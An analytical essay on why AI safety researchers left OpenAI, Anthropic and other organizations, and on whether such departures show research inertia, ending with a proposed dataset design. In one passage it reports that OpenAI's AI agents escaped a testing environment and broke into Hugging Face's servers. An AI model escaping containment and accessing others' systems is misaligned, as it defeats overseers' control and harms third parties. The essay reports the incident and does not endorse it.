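These new organizations show that people sometimes leave to pursue a different agenda, but not that existing ones can't diversify. Redwood developed AI control internally, and METR's work began at the Alignment Research Center. New organizations are also easier to notice than internal changes. When an employer accepts a researcher's proposal for a new agenda, nobody leaves and there may be no announcement.

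A new organization can also give people a stronger voice than they had as employees. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. An OpenAI employee could hardly have published such a report without the company's permission.

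People also join OpenAI from other organizations that work on AI safety. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, where he again worked on testing models for misalignment. Before they joined, Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic. These moves spread useful methods, but they also make the organizations more alike and so more likely to share mistakes.

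### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote in the thread announcing his resignation that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that can improve itself. He thought private companies shouldn't take that risk on their own. He supported agreements between American companies to slow down and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

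Coxon hadn't worked on a safety team, and he didn't propose a different safety agenda. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Three weeks later, Curi summarized his resignation as an attack on Anthropic's safety practices. A researcher who used such summaries to classify departures would probably record an accusation of existing misconduct, when Coxon's main objection was to the race.

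Coxon's threat model was close to that of people who stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He voiced these concerns while staying at the company, so we can't infer from a resignation that the person who left took the danger more seriously than colleagues who stayed.

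David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI product launches, resigned mainly over the company's conduct. His resignation became public on October 3. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

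Still, Robinson's complaint is closer to an accusation of inertia than Coxon's. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Robinson thought this method "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as AI becomes more capable. If he is right, OpenAI kept using a method that suited weaker systems after its systems had become too capable for it. But the method is for releasing products, so his departure is little evidence of whether OpenAI's safety researchers were studying the right problems.

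On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritize safety to leave the frontier AI companies. His advice applies whatever research they do, so it isn't a judgment on any particular agenda. Hirschman's worry applies here, because if the most concerned people leave, the companies lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision. Brundage had given colleagues the opposite message in 2024, telling them that OpenAI needed people who cared about its mission and that speaking up usually has milder consequences than employees expect.

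### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the start of October 2026. Dismissals don't fit easily into Hirschman's scheme because the employer makes the choice, but they can affect how much the remaining employees voice objections. This is one reason the dispute drew so much attention.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

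The three responded in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a different account of each dismissal:

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. The letter says that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
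- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked for its removal, but the IT department failed to act. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He said that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

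They also denied being the source of a leak to The Information about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. They said the resulting article had damaged their own efforts to limit such models. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell which account is right, and it may not be the same one for each person involved.

The dispute does touch on research direction. Before joining OpenAI, all three had helped start a joint paper on monitorability, which is how well people can follow an AI system's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. In their letter, they urged the company not to pursue developments that would make its models harder to monitor. But they also quoted an OpenAI leader who had publicly described monitorability as fragile and getting worse, so the two sides seem to agree that the research matters. They may disagree about how much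 the company should give up to protect it.

OpenAI's next actions will be more informative than either side's statements. According to the letter, Altman promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. If OpenAI keeps this promise and assigns other people to monitorability, the dismissals probably had little to do with its agenda. If it drops both the access and the monitorability work, the researchers' account will become more plausible, though OpenAI could also cut back for unrelated reasons.

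### How much these disputes concerned research

| Departure | Main dispute | Who or what had changed | The work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations team, 2024 | Research agenda | MIRI | Continued independently, with less secure funding |
| Leike, 2024 | Resources and priorities | OpenAI, on his account | Similar work at Anthropic |
| Brundage, 2024 | Freedom to publish, and independence | His tolerance for the restrictions, and perhaps the restrictions | Independent policy work, while OpenAI divided his team |
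| Coxon, 2026 | The race between companies | AI systems, and his willingness to take part | He left the industry |
| Robinson, 2026 | Safety culture | AI systems, while OpenAI's method stayed the same, on his account | Too early to tell |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Handling of information, or safety against corporate interests | OpenAI's norms, on their account | Too early to tell |

Only the first departure was clearly a dispute about which research to do, and in that case the organization had changed its mind. None clearly fits the pattern we would expect from inertia, in which a researcher changes her mind about an agenda, fails to persuade her colleagues and leaves. This is only weak evidence against inertia, because five of the six rows concern large AI companies, while critics often accuse small nonprofits of inertia. A researcher who quietly leaves a 12-person nonprofit because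 she no longer believes in its agenda is unlikely to make the news.

### Why public departures are a poor sample

Suppose 100 people leave safety jobs in a year (the numbers are invented). Twenty leave over the research agenda, 20 over the organization's conduct, and 60 for ordinary reasons such as family or a better offer. If 40 percent of the conduct group explain their departure publicly, compared with 10 percent of the agenda group and 5 percent of the rest, there will be 13 public explanations. Eight will be about conduct and two about the agenda, even though equal numbers left for each reason.

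Uneven public attention also distorts the record of departures. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that Coxon's thread had reached 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation post. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, whereas Leike had led one of the most prominent alignment teams in the world. Fortune (2026) attributed the difference partly to public opinion, which had turned against data centers early in 2026. View counts therefore reflect the public mood more than the seriousness of a dispute.

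Some former employees couldn't freely explain why they left. From at least 2019, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize it or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, which was often most of their pay. The practice became public in May 2024, after Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. The silence of someone who left before then is almost no evidence that they were content. The founders of Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center left OpenAI during those years, so their public explanations may be incomplete.

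People may also keep quiet for tactical reasons. The Obsolete Newsletter suggests that criticizing a company on leaving puts pressure on it but may discourage other safety-minded people from joining. Such criticism could do more harm than good if the company's leaders are open to persuasion. A polite farewell could therefore come from someone with no complaints or from someone with serious complaints who still has some hope for the company.

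Other people's explanations don't settle why the staff left. Fortune reported in August 2024 that more than half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left within a few months. Kokotajlo suspected that many of them shared his belief that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it, but acknowledged that he couldn't speak for all of them. A 2024 Fortune article on the May departures described Altman's direct role as unclear, but called it hard to believe that his leadership was unconnected to them.

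The biggest gap is that we have no normal turnover rate for comparison. If 30 percent of all a company's researchers leave each year, we should expect 15 of its 50 safety researchers to leave. If only 10 percent do, we should expect five departures, and the chance of 15 or more is less than one in 10,000. Fifteen departures would then probably mean that something about the safety team was driving people out, unless a group of friends had left together.

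The Obsolete Newsletter made a rough count of 29 OpenAI authors on four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, and found that only five still worked at the company in October 2024. That is a loss of roughly 30 percent a year. There is no similar count for employees who worked on products, and some authors may have been counted more than once.

Growth makes tenure misleading as well. Robinson wrote that three and a half years had made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, but rapid hiring could make that true even if few people had left. If a company doubles in size every year and nobody leaves, someone who joined three and a half years ago will have been there longer than 91 percent of her colleagues. OpenAI more than doubled its staff, from 770 to about 1,700, in the year after Altman's brief removal.

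### What a usable dataset would record

Existing collections of complaints can't correct these problems. Fortune (2025) described "The OpenAI Files", which two watchdog groups assembled from legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters. Such a collection is useful for finding cases, but it omits people who left without complaint or complained only in private.

A usable dataset would start from complete staff lists at perhaps 20 organizations, including small nonprofits, and follow everyone who joined or left. For each departure, it would record:

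- the person's role, length of service and research agenda;
- whether she resigned, was dismissed or reached the end of a contract;
- her reasons and the organization's reasons, collected separately and in confidence, with a second interview a year later;
- whether she had argued for a change before leaving, and what happened;
- any legal or financial terms that limit what she can say;
- what she worked on next, and who took over her old work during the following year.

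The researchers running the study would need statements made before the dispute to establish who had changed. They could ask everyone each year which agenda their organization should pursue, as in the survey of safety staff proposed earlier, and compare the answers with the organization's published plans. They should also record people who disagreed and stayed, because otherwise they could not tell whether disagreement makes people more likely to leave.

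The most useful comparison would be between the doubters and the believers who leave after evidence emerges against an agenda. Suppose 30 researchers work on the agenda, and 15 have come to doubt it while 15 still believe in it. If six doubters and one believer leave over the next year while the agenda continues, inertia is a plausible explanation. If six believers and one doubter leave after the organization changes direction, it has probably responded to the evidence. Seven people leave in both cases, so a study would need to record their views of the agenda to distinguish the two.

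Collecting 100 departures over the research agenda, the kind that matters most here, would take five years. This assumes that each of the 20 organizations has 25 people and loses a fifth of them each year, for 100 departures annually, and that a fifth of those are over the agenda. The study could start sooner with past departures, but it would have to rely on people's memories, and some of those who left OpenAI before 2024 might still be reluctant to talk.
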